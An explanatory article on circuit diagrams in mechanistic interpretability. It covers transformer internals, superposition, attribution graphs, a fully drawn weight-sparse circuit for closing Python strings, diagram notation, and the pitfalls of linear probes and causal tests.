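# Circuit diagrams in mechanistic interpretability: drawing detection, signal routing and output mapping

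## What a circuit diagram shows

In the study of neural networks, a circuit diagram is a drawing of the parts of a network that researchers believe produce one behaviour, with lines for the connections between them. The drawings come from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out from the numbers inside a trained network what procedures it follows. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this work to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. Researchers have to recover the procedures because nobody writes them. Training adjusts a model's weights, which number in the billions in large models, until its predictions improve, and whatever method the model learns for closing a quotation mark or naming a state capital is spread across those weights, unlabelled.

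A circuit diagram represents a claim that certain parts of a model, connected in a certain way, produce a certain behaviour on certain inputs. Each part is called a node and each connection an edge. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) includes a diagram with 12 nodes and 9 edges for a model that has to close a string in Python code with either a single or a double quotation mark. The diagram accounts only for that choice, in text of that kind. Explaining how the same model picks a variable name would require a separate diagram.

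### The transformer underneath

Most recent circuit diagrams depict transformers, the architecture of today's large language models. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each one into a vector: a list of numbers, hundreds of them in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer then adds to that vector. In the notation of Rai and colleagues, the vector at token position $i$ after layer $l$ is

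$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $a$ comes from the layer's attention heads and $f$ from its MLP (multi-layer perceptron), the block that holds the layer's neurons. The running vector $h$ is the residual stream. Because layers only ever add to it, the stream at any depth equals the token's original vector plus everything that earlier layers wrote, and a layer can erase something only by adding its negative. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. A part in an early layer affects a part many layers later by writing in a direction that the later part reads, and multiplying the first part's output weights by the second part's input weights gives the strength of that link. This is what entitles a researcher to draw a line between two parts that sit nowhere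 near each other.

MLP neurons work within one token position. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes it through a nonlinear function and writes the result back in a direction of its own. Attention heads do the moving between positions. At every position a head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream. It compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and converts the matches into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. Its output at position $i$ is then

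$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's value and output matrices. Queries and keys enter only through $A$, so they set where the head reads from. The value and output matrices set what it carries. Elhage and colleagues stress that one can study the two separately, and they call them the QK circuit and the OV circuit, a narrower use of "circuit" than the usual one.

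After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Elhage and colleagues first analyze a transformer with no layers, which can only embed a token and unembed it. Such a model can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but it can't use earlier tokens because only attention moves information between positions. This is why attention heads appear in so many language-model circuits.

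### Why a single neuron is often a poor node

Only some neurons make good nodes in a circuit diagram, although neurons are the obvious choice. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. No shared property explains this, since the images that excite the neuron contain distinct whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. Labelling its node "cat" would be wrong whenever a car appeared, and its edges are even harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations that can't be read separately.

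The usual explanation, still a hypothesis, is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a direction spread over many neurons. This is possible because a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. The overlap between these directions does little harm as long as the properties rarely occur together. Olah and colleagues found an example in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs.

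The bottleneck is tighter in transformers. An MLP layer typically has four neurons for every dimension of the residual stream, according to Elhage and colleagues. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 layers of neurons have written to the residual stream, which has only one dimension for every 100 of those neurons.

Researchers have avoided the problem by changing either the unit of analysis or the network. The first approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns a large dictionary of features from a model's activations (the values its parts take on a given input). A feature is a direction or unit in those activations that seems to stand for one property. Gao and colleagues took the second approach and trained transformers in which most weights are zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has only a handful of connections,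 which makes it hard to spread a concept across many of them.

### What counts as a circuit

Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a "computational subgraph" of a network, meaning a set of features and the weighted connections between them. Later researchers extended the definition to include whole components, such as attention heads. A circuit now means a subset of a model's parts and connections that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour.

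Rai and colleagues introduce the idea with a small example that has two attention heads. The text is "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", and the model receives the surname as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". The first head records, at the position of "urs", that the preceding token was "D". The second head, at the final "D", finds that record and raises the logit for "urs". Elhage and colleagues named heads like the second one "induction heads".

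A circuit diagram makes a claim that needs measurements to support it, because one can draw a box round any set of parts. Ablation replaces a part's activation with zero, an average or some other neutral value to see what changes. Gao and colleagues, for instance, freeze a deleted node at its mean over the training text. Activation patching replaces a part's activation on one input with its activation on another. For example, copying a head's activation from a run on a double-quoted string into a run on a single-quoted one would test whether that head carries information about the type of quotation mark.

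Direct logit attribution splits each logit into one term per component. Setting aside a normalisation step, this works because the final residual stream vector is a sum of the components' outputs and the unembedding is linear. If a head's output adds 2 to the logit of "Austin" and 0.5 to that of "Sacramento", its direct attribution to the difference is 1.5. The method leaves out a component's effects through later components, which can be most of its effect. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) identifies one head in the open-weight model Qwen3-8B that accounts for less than 1% of the direct attribution towards refusing a request, but knocking it out reduced the direct contributions of five of the six later heads Frank tested.

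### From curve detectors to feature graphs

Six OpenAI researchers published *Zoom In* in the online journal Distill in March 2020. The nodes in its circuit diagrams are mostly individual neurons of InceptionV1, and the edges are the network's weights. One diagram shows the 5×5 grid of weights connecting an early curve detector to a more sophisticated one of the same orientation, and the positive weights in the grid form a curve. Detectors for the opposite orientation connect through negative weights. Olah and colleagues could therefore read a procedure for finding curves directly from the weights. They checked this interpretation by setting the weights of a new curve detector by hand, and the new detector reproduced much of the original's behaviour.

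*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, published by Anthropic in December 2021, extended the approach to language models. It covers only transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, and the paper describes the lack of MLPs as a major weakness. Circuit diagrams began to show features on a large scale in March 2025, when Anthropic published two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The researchers built a replacement model in which 30 million learned features stand in for the MLP neurons. They then traced how those features contribute to one another and to the answer on a single prompt. This produced an attribution graph, which they pruned and simplified by hand until it fitted in a figure. For a prompt about the capital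 of the state containing Dallas, the figure runs from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combines with "capital" to lead to "say Austin".

These first graphs took the original model's attention patterns as given. A later update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series, added a way to decompose attention as well. Outsiders can now make and study these graphs too. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, announced a series of circuit-tracing and graph tools between August 2025 and April 2026. It also lists community projects, including one by Michael Kenney that searches attribution graphs for motifs, or recurring patterns of connection. Olah and colleagues guessed in 2020 that motifs might matter more than individual circuits in the long run. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's downstream connections help predict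 whether it will steer the model's behaviour.

### Where the comparison with electronics fails

The labels in a neural circuit diagram are conclusions drawn by researchers, unlike the symbols in an electronic schematic, which denote components that someone chose and installed. A researcher looks at the inputs on which a part is most active, decides what they have in common and writes a short name beside the node. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their own labels are rough and lose a good deal of detail. The features in their graphs also belong to a replacement model, which copies the original imperfectly, so they treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model.

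Circuit diagrams of neural networks also leave out nearly everything, whereas a missing wire in an engineer's schematic is a mistake. The main account of curve detectors in *Zoom In* omits a long tail of smaller connections. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even in those, they write, they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

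The same weight can also take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, according to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), whereas a resistor on a circuit board has one place and one set of neighbours. Lindsey and colleagues prefer to compare their work to a neuroscientist's wiring diagram of a brain. This comparison is more accurate because neuroscientists also have to discover the parts before they can draw them.

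### Detection, routing and output mapping

Many language-model circuits follow a rough sequence of detection, routing and output mapping. In detection, parts of the circuit respond to something in the input. Routing determines where the detected signal goes and whether it takes effect. Output mapping, also called translation, turns an internal signal into higher or lower logits for particular tokens. In the string-closing circuit, neurons in the earliest MLP layer respond to the opening quotation mark and its type, an attention head carries the type forward to the end of the string, and the matching mark receives a higher logit.

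The grouping is an unofficial reading aid, but several researchers have arrived at something similar. The closest is the scheme of "detect", "route" and "generate" in Frank's *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), which is based on experiments on how open-weight models handle politically sensitive questions. Frank's terms are too broad to describe a circuit in detail. Detection means that a simple linear classifier can read a concept off the model's internal state, routing is the learned process that leads from the concept to a policy such as answering or refusing, and the output is a whole response. Frank infers routing from interventions that change the response while leaving detection intact, and says that the accompanying figure is not a directly observed circuit map. The follow-up, *How Alignment Routes*, identifies more specific components. In Qwen3-8B, a detection signal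 forms at layers 15 and 16, a "gate" head at layer 17 responds to it, and later "amplifier" heads strengthen the push towards refusal. Frank presents this too as a working model.

Chris Olah's notation in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) is finer. X is a feature that detects some property, prev(X) is a feature that marks X as present at the previous token, and say(X) is a feature that makes the model produce X. These correspond closely to detection, signal routing and output mapping, although prev(X) is the result of routing, and the attention head that wrote it does the routing.

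Olah's account of copying heads also shows why a node does not always fit into a single stage. A copying head reads X at one position and writes say(X) at another, so it routes a signal and maps it towards an output in one step. An induction head also does this, but its queries and keys must first select a token that followed an earlier copy of the current one.

Some circuits lack a stage. The curve circuit in *Zoom In* consists only of detectors, with simple ones feeding better ones. Gao and colleagues describe a circuit that also fits these stages poorly, which determines how to close a nested list in Python. One attention head averages an open-bracket signal over all the preceding text, and a second applies a threshold to the average. These operations are arithmetic, and calling them routing because attention heads carry them out would hide what the heads compute.

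## Nodes, edges and a diagram drawn in full

The string-closing circuit divides into stages more cleanly than the one for nested lists, and it is small enough to follow from the first token to the last. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published it in November 2025 in a figure that shows all its nodes and edges. The task is one of 20 they wrote by hand, in each of which a model trained on Python code chooses between two continuations. Here the opening is `("` or `('` and the answer is the matching `")` or `')`, each a single token. The two versions of a prompt differ only in the opening token, so any difference between the two answers must start there.

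### Two strings, followed through the circuit

We assume that the double-quoted `print("hello world` and the single-quoted `print('hello world` each split into four tokens: `print`, the bracket with its quotation mark, `hello` and `world`.

The circuit begins at the second token. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plainer account of the same work, describes one residual channel (a single coordinate of the residual stream) that encodes double quotes and another that encodes single quotes. These are channels 205 and 207 in the figure. Two neurons in the model's earliest MLP layer, one detecting double quotes and the other single quotes, convert them into two new signals. Channel 985, which Gao and colleagues label a "quote detector", is positive after either kind of opening mark. Channel 460, the "quote type classifier", is positive after a double quote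 and negative after a single one.

The next step in the drawing is in layer 10, where attention head 82 takes its key from the quote detector and its value from the quote type classifier. The head's query at the last token is a positive constant, so it matches best with the position with the highest key, which is the opening mark. The head copies the value from there to the last position and writes the result to channel 83. A positive number in that channel favours `")` and a negative one favours `')`.

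Some small numbers make the steps easier to check. They are invented for illustration and are not the model's own. Let $d$ be the output of the double-quote neuron and $s$ that of the single-quote neuron, and let

$$\text{detector} = d + s, \qquad \text{type} = d - s$$

At the opening token of the double-quoted string, $d = 1$ and $s = 0$, so the detector is 1 and the type is +1. In the single-quoted string $d = 0$ and $s = 1$, so the detector is again 1 but the type is −1. Both signals are 0 at every other token. If the attention score is six times the detector, the four positions have scores of 0, 6, 0 and 0, and the opening mark receives a weight of

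$$\frac{e^6}{e^6 + 3} \approx 0.99$$

Channel 83 then holds about +0.99 for the first string and −0.99 for the second. Suppose the unembedding adds three times this number to the logit of `")` and subtracts the same amount from the logit of `')`. The logit of `")` is about 6 higher than that of `')` in the first string and about 6 lower in the second, so the correct token gets more than 99% of their combined probability.

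The type signal is zero everywhere except at the opening mark, so in this example a head that spread its attention evenly would still produce an output of the right sign, but a weak one. In a text of 100 tokens, uniform attention leaves 0.01 in channel 83, whereas the key keeps the value at about 0.80.

The 12 nodes fall into the three stages as follows.

| Stage | Nodes | Function |
|---|---|---|
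| Detection | MLP reads of channels 205 and 207; neurons 2790 and 863; MLP writes to channels 985 and 460 | Register that a string has opened, and with which mark |
| Routing | Attention reads of channels 985 and 460; the query, key and value of head 82 | Find the opening mark and carry its type to the last token |
| Output mapping | Attention write to channel 83 | Hold a signed number that selects the closing mark |

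Channels 985 and 460 each count as two nodes because the MLP writes them and the attention head reads them. No edge joins the write to the read, since both belong to the same channel. Six of the nine edges are weights going into or out of the two neurons. The other three connect the quote detector to the key, the type classifier to the value, and the value to channel 83. The paper's text calls channels 985 and 460 neurons, although the neurons in the figure are 2790 and 863.

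The query has no incoming edge because Gao and colleagues treat it as a constant. To check this simplification, they fixed the query at one value across all the training text, which raised the model's loss by 0.000026 nats per token. Setting the query to zero raised the loss by 0.000147 nats per token, more than five times as much.

Even a diagram with every node and edge is incomplete, because the count starts after the embedding and stops before the unembedding. It leaves out the weights that turn tokens into channels 205 and 207, and those that turn channel 83 into logits. The count therefore includes less of output mapping than of detection or signal routing. The models also have a dense table that adjusts the next-token logits based only on the current token. The table makes the same adjustment for both example strings, because they end in the same token.

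### Making a model with so few connections

An ordinary transformer would need a larger diagram than this one. Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted its training text equally well, and found that the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller on average.

To enforce sparsity, they keep only the largest weights in every matrix after each training step and set the rest to zero. The model starts dense, and the number of weights they keep falls gradually over the first half of training. Zeroed weights still receive gradients, so a connection can return if a later update makes its weight large enough. They limit activations less strictly, letting through only the quarter of values furthest from zero at each place where a node can sit. When the number of nonzero weights was held constant, wider models made better predictions and had more compact circuits.

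Sparse training thins out the whole model, but it doesn't identify the parts that close strings. For that, the researchers use a pruning algorithm that learns an on-off switch $m_i$ for every node $i$:

$$\tilde{x}_i = m_i x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar{x}_i, \qquad m_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

Here $x_i$ is the node's activation and $\bar{x}_i$ is its mean over the training text, so a switch at 0 ablates the node. The algorithm looks for the switches that minimise

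$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

where the first term is the loss on the task and the second charges a price $\lambda$ for each node kept. Because a switch jumps between 0 and 1, it provides no useful gradient, so the algorithm stores a continuous number behind each switch and borrows the slope of a smooth curve when it updates that number. The aim is the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

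Each switch has the same setting on every prompt and at every token position, so Gao and colleagues call their circuits global, in contrast to graphs that hold for only one example. Their algorithm removes nodes, and every nonzero weight between two surviving nodes counts as an edge. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues prune edges instead. Gao and colleagues say pruning edges would be ideal, but they chose nodes because the computation is simpler.

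The pruning algorithm tends to leave behind a few nodes that hardly matter, which the researchers removed by hand to produce the published figure. They also used activation patching to check their descriptions of the nodes, and spent about a day on each circuit. The string task was one of three they picked for close study because the circuits looked simple, so it represents the method at its best. Pruned models are often badly calibrated, so the researchers rescale and shift the final logits, which affects the scores. They are not sure that this step is principled in general.

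OpenAI describes the drawn connections as sufficient and necessary, meaning that the circuit still works without the rest of the model and that the model fails without the circuit. The method removes nodes by freezing them at their mean values. Drori (2026) obtained similarly small circuits in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* but disputes that they match what the unpruned model does.

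The drawing also omits most of its components' connections. The two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues find this ratio encouraging because someone tracing the circuit without knowing the task would have only a few dozen connections to check. The other 32 edges may still matter outside the task. On ordinary training text, for example, channel 83 is close to zero outside strings. The drawing does not show what returns it to zero after a string closes, because the task ends at the closing mark.

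Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Much of this gap comes from hardware. A graphics processor gets most of its speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a matrix break up those blocks. An H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second when multiplying solid blocks, but only about 60 trillion for everything else. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models of this kind will never be as efficient as dense ones, and they had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

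They did make a first attempt to link the two kinds of model by training a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one. Before every attention and MLP block, "bridges" translate each model's activations into the other's. The sparse model closed strings with a circuit much like the one in the figure. On a double-quoted prompt, the researchers moved its quote-type channel towards the value it takes for a single quote and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. Its activations therefore contain a direction that affects its choice of quotation mark, and the sparse channel helped to find it. The experiment does not show whether the dense model computes that direction with a similar pair of neurons.

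### Reading the marks on the page

Circuit diagrams have no standard notation. The string-closing figure is a good reference because Gao and colleagues define nearly every mark in it.

| Mark | Meaning in the string-closing figure |
|---|---|
| Columns | One per token, in reading order; the bundle of vertical lines under a token is its residual stream |
| Dashed horizontal lines | Boundaries between layers, with later layers further down |
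| Black numbers | Index of a channel or neuron, not the size of anything |
| Red and blue numbers | Positive and negative weights or biases, respectively |
| A cross in a circle | Multiplication by a single number |
| Lines that merge | Addition |
| Grey parts | Parts of the circuit that are inactive at that token |
| Missing layers | Layers that the researchers judged irrelevant to the task |

Readers can't assume that any of these choices holds in another figure. Anthropic's attribution graphs run upwards, with the prompt along the bottom and the output at the top. Colour is even less reliable. The activation displays that Drori uses to examine weight-sparse circuits show negative values in red and positive ones in blue, while the string-closing figure uses the opposite colours for weights. A reader who assumed the two colour keys matched would get the quote type backwards.

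Because the figure has a column for each token, the same part can appear several times. Neurons 2790 and 863 appear under both the opening and the closing mark, but each counts as only one of the 12 nodes because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. In an attribution graph, a feature that is active at two tokens counts as two nodes, so node counts from the two kinds of diagram are not comparable.

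A grey neuron is part of the circuit but inactive at that token, as the quote neurons are at a word like `hello`. A layer missing from the diagram is outside the circuit, which means the model can still do the task when the layer's nodes are frozen at their mean activations. Such a layer may still affect other predictions. For example, this figure omits everything between the first MLP layer and the attention in layer 10, although those layers contribute to other aspects of predicting Python.

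Another panel, on the left of the figure, plots the activations of important nodes on a few task examples, which Gao and colleagues describe as cherry-picked. These examples explain the labels but are not evidence that the labels are right.

### Choosing what counts as a node

Gao and colleagues chose the smallest nodes they could: an individual neuron, an attention channel, or one component's read from or write to a single residual channel. Each corresponds to a row or column of a weight matrix. Many other diagrams use a whole attention head as a node, as in the two-head example with "Mr Dursley".

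At that coarser scale, the string-closing circuit would have two boxes, one for the first MLP layer and one for head 82, with a single arrow between them. This drawing would be correct and quicker to read, but it would not show the central fact about the mechanism, that one signal sets where the head reads and another sets what it copies.

Finer nodes, by contrast, quickly become numerous in dense models, where learned features usually replace neurons. Gao and colleagues cite earlier feature circuits with thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges. Researchers usually group features that seem to play the same role into one node. This makes a figure readable, but the grouping is a judgement, and two parts that look redundant on one task may differ on another. Gao and colleagues merged some apparently redundant nodes in their bracket-counting circuit and caution that merging can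 hide superposition.

A diagram can use different shapes to distinguish kinds of node. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes the shapes used on Neuronpedia. Circles are features from a transcoder, a sparse network trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Triangles are attention features, which come from a learned substitute for the attention layers called Low-Rank Sparse Attention. Only triangles can represent information arriving from another token position. Selecting a triangle opens a list of the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to its attention from one position to another. Neuronpedia offers these mixed graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model.

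Neuronpedia also has a viewer for the MLP layers of a model from the weight-sparse project, which comes with a warning that nobody has fully validated it. Each neuron there has two sets of examples and two labels, one for its positive values and one for its negative values. One neuron is most positive on the Python keyword `for` and most negative on the built-in function `sorted`. The quote type classifier also needs two labels, since "double quote" would describe only its positive values, and its negative values carry just as much information.

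### Three things an edge can mean

An edge can stand for a weight, an estimated contribution on one prompt, or a measured causal effect. The arrow looks the same in each case, so the reader has to check the caption or the method to know which it stands for.

In the string-closing figure, an edge is a nonzero entry in a weight matrix. This weight is the same for every input, and it gives the change in the receiving part for each unit of change in the sending part. It does not show how often the sending part is active or whether other parts cancel its effect.

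In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer and calculated the strength of every direct link between its tokens, features and outputs. The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN", but the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. A diagram of the strongest weights would show that link with the thickest line. However, its estimated effect on the model's output is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths push "utions" back down, and the small effect that remains makes predictions worse. Turner, Wu and Batson call such connections interference weights and attribute them to superposition in the residual stream.

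Large weights sometimes do show what a feature responds to. In the same model, a feature for Chinese text has its largest weights on the bytes that begin Chinese characters, as one would hope. But one can't tell from the weights alone whether they are misleading. Another feature, which responds to line breaks, has its largest positive incoming weights from token positions, which suggests that it tracks how far into the text it is. However, position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two inputs nearly cancel.

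In an attribution graph, an edge is an estimated contribution on one prompt. The documentation of *circuit-tracer*, a software library for making such graphs, defines it as the direct effect of an active feature, an input token or an error node (the part of an activation that the features fail to rebuild) on another feature or an output logit. In the simplest case this is a product:

$$\text{contribution} = \text{activation of the source} \times \text{weight}$$

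If the source node is inactive, its contribution is zero and the edge disappears, however large the weight. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding interference weights was their main reason for studying attribution graphs. But each attribution graph covers only one prompt. A missing edge may only mean that the source was inactive on that prompt, and the graph doesn't show what the connection does on others.

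A contribution can even change sign from one prompt to another. In the invented example above, the weight from the value to channel 83 is the same for both strings, but its contribution is +0.99 in the double-quoted string and −0.99 in the single-quoted one. In a figure of weights, this connection would be a red line. In figures of contributions with the same colours, it would be red for the double-quoted string and blue for the single-quoted one.

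A researcher measures a causal effect by changing something and recording what happens. Lin and colleagues describe Weightpedia, a project in which Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim do this for individual weights in the sparse model from Gao's team. The two researchers set one weight to zero and measure how far the model's predictions shift across many samples of code. They then try to write a rule that predicts when the weight matters. The result depends on the replacement value and on the samples. For example, a weight that matters only inside nested loops could appear useless on samples without them.

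Contributions and causal effects are easy to confuse because both concern what happened on a given input. In the string-closing example, the quote detector has no estimated contribution to channel 83 but has a large causal effect on it. The original method of *Circuit Tracing* holds attention patterns fixed. Applied to head 82, it gives the quote type classifier an edge to channel 83 but gives the quote detector none, because the detector affects only the attention pattern. For the 100-token text, removing the detector spreads attention evenly and lowers channel 83 from 0.80 to 0.01.

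The opposite error is to treat a causal effect as a direct connection. Freezing the residual channel that encodes double quotes would disrupt the final choice of quotation mark, so a diagram of measured effects could reasonably include an arrow from that channel to the logit of `")`. But no single weight corresponds to that arrow. The effect passes through an MLP neuron, two more residual channels and an attention head, and the arrow would be just as accurate if the effect took a different path.

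## Detection: parts that respond to something in the input

Half of the nodes in the string-closing diagram belong to the detection stage. A node labeled "quote detector" there may respond to other things in other code, since the model was trained on all kinds of Python. The label is easy to accept because the task contains only strings and their quotation marks.

A researcher who labels a node "X detector" claims that the node is active when X is present, that it is silent when X is absent, and that later parts of the model use its signal. A neuron that responds to every quotation mark and every comma meets the first condition for a quotation mark detector but not the second. Researchers can't establish the third condition from the node's activations alone, because it depends on the rest of the network.

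The meaning of "active" also matters, because most nodes take a range of values. Gao and colleagues tested whether signal strength matters by replacing every node in their circuits with a step function that can output only two values. The circuits could often still do their tasks, although the results were noisy. One exception was a node in the nested-list circuit that takes three meaningful values, for text outside a list, inside one list and inside two. "List detector" would be a poor label for this node, because its value also indicates how deep the nesting goes. Signal strength also matters for some attention keys, which grow steadily through the text and so make a head favour recent tokens.

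### Top-activating examples

Labels usually come from the passages where a node is most active. Reading these takes little effort and often gives a good first guess, but they show only the node's strongest activations.

Suppose a text contains 1,000 double quotation marks, and a neuron is strongly active at 900 of them and weakly active at 2,000 commas. The 20 strongest examples will all be quotation marks, so "double-quote detector" will look like a perfect label even though only 31% of the tokens that activate the neuron are quotation marks. If a later part of the model adds up the neuron's weak signals, the commas may matter more. The top examples also don't include the 100 quotation marks that the neuron missed.

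### Linear probes and their controls

A linear probe approaches the question from the other side. The researcher starts with a property, such as whether a sentence is about politics, and trains a small classifier to predict it from the model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the standard form:

$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$, training sets $W$ and $b$, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. Researchers label the examples in advance, so they test the probe on examples both with and without the property. But a probe on the residual stream has access to everything that earlier layers have written there. It can show that information is available at layer 15 without identifying the head or neuron that supplied it, so a good probe score does not by itself justify labeling a node in a circuit diagram.

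A probe can also score well for reasons that have little to do with the model, such as memorising individual words. Control tasks check for this by giving each word a random label, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains. If the probe learns the random labels just as well, its score reflects its own capacity to memorise.

Two single-author preprints by Frank from 2026 show how much these controls matter. In the earlier one, Frank collected 24 prompts on politically sensitive subjects in China, such as Tiananmen and Tibet, and 24 matched control prompts. Probes trained to tell the two groups apart reached 100% accuracy at every layer tested in all nine models. But probes in Qwen3-8B also reached 100% when separating food from technology, and from layer 3 onwards when Frank randomly shuffled the political labels.

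A perfect score on the training prompts would have appeared whether or not Qwen3-8B represented political sensitivity. Only 48 activation vectors had to be separated, and each has 4,096 dimensions. In a space that large, a flat boundary can divide 48 points into any two groups unless the points happen to line up.

In a more demanding test, Frank trained each probe on five of the six political topics and tested it on the sixth. Shuffled labels have no pattern that could carry over to a new topic, and Frank reports in the later preprint that the accuracy of probes trained on them fell to chance. Probes trained on the real labels still did well, which is better evidence that the models represent something the topics share.

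Models with good probe scores still behaved differently from one another. The table compares four models' probe scores at their best layer with human-reviewed labels for their answers to sensitive questions in Chinese. An answer could receive more than one label.

| Model | Probe accuracy on held-out topics | Main types of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | Propaganda 94%, accurate 3% |
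| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 93.8% | Propaganda 78%, evasive 41% |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | Accurate 88%, refusal 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | Evasive 59%, accurate 34% |

Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini have the same probe score, but one mostly repeated propaganda and the other mostly avoided the question. Something other than how well a probe can read the topic must explain this difference.

The probe scores are less precise than they look. Two of the topics, Hong Kong and COVID, had only one sensitive prompt and one control each. Frank also chose the best layer after seeing the results. In GLM-4-9B, accuracy averaged 78.8% over a band of middle and late layers fixed in advance, compared with 94.8% at the best layer. The probes and the answers also came from different sets of prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that each model detected the sensitivity of the questions it answered.

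A low probe score is also hard to interpret, because a linear probe can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages.

### The same node on ordinary code

Another way to check a label is to examine how one node behaves across the full range of text the model trained on. Gao and colleagues did this for the string-closing circuit and found that only some of its nodes have exactly one meaning on that text. The others also do something else when the model is not closing a string.

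Gao and colleagues' software shows passages from several points in a node's range, from the lowest 0.1% of activations to the highest 0.1%. In the invented example, this would reveal the commas, which would appear among the middling activations. They illustrate the display with channel 83, whose sign corresponds to the type of quotation mark across the training text, as it does in the task. They say they cherry-picked this node and that others have less tidy meanings.

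They also list this mixing of meanings as a limitation of their method, especially in circuits for more complex tasks. A concept is often spread over several nodes that also have other functions, although less so than in dense models. The label on such a node may be accurate for the task's prompts but wrong as a general description. Deleting a "quote detector" to change how the model closes strings could therefore alter its behaviour in code that contains no strings.

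### Whether later parts use the signal

All the evidence so far concerns when a signal is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the signal and see what happens. A layer can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later part of the model uses, and a probe would detect it just as easily as a signal that determines the answer.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared what a probe reads with what affects a model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open-weight model, factual statements to judge as true or false and instructed it to answer incorrectly. They then took an existing probe for truth and split the model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder. If $w$ is the probe's weight vector and $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, the feature's weight in the probe is

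$$c_i = w^\top d_i$$

They ranked the features by the size of $c_i$, and again by how sensitive the gap between the "True" and "False" logits was to each one. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common. That is well above the 0.61 expected by chance, but most of the probe's top features were not among those to which the answer was most sensitive.

The researchers next removed groups of features from the activations. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features. But the probe's reading shifted by 24% when they removed the probe-only features and by only 5% when they removed the shared ones.

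Some of this difference was expected because Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly for their effect on the answer. The gap also narrowed when they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing the shared features then changed 12% of answers, compared with 8.5% for the probe-only features. The more useful finding is that removing the features with the largest weights in a probe can disturb the probe substantially while leaving most of the model's answers unchanged.

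A part of a model can also affect the output when probes recover little from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count objects in an image. In the middle layers, patching the tokens that cover the objects changed the prediction, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from those tokens, but patching them no longer affected the prediction, so a researcher who relied on probes would have put the detector in the wrong layer.

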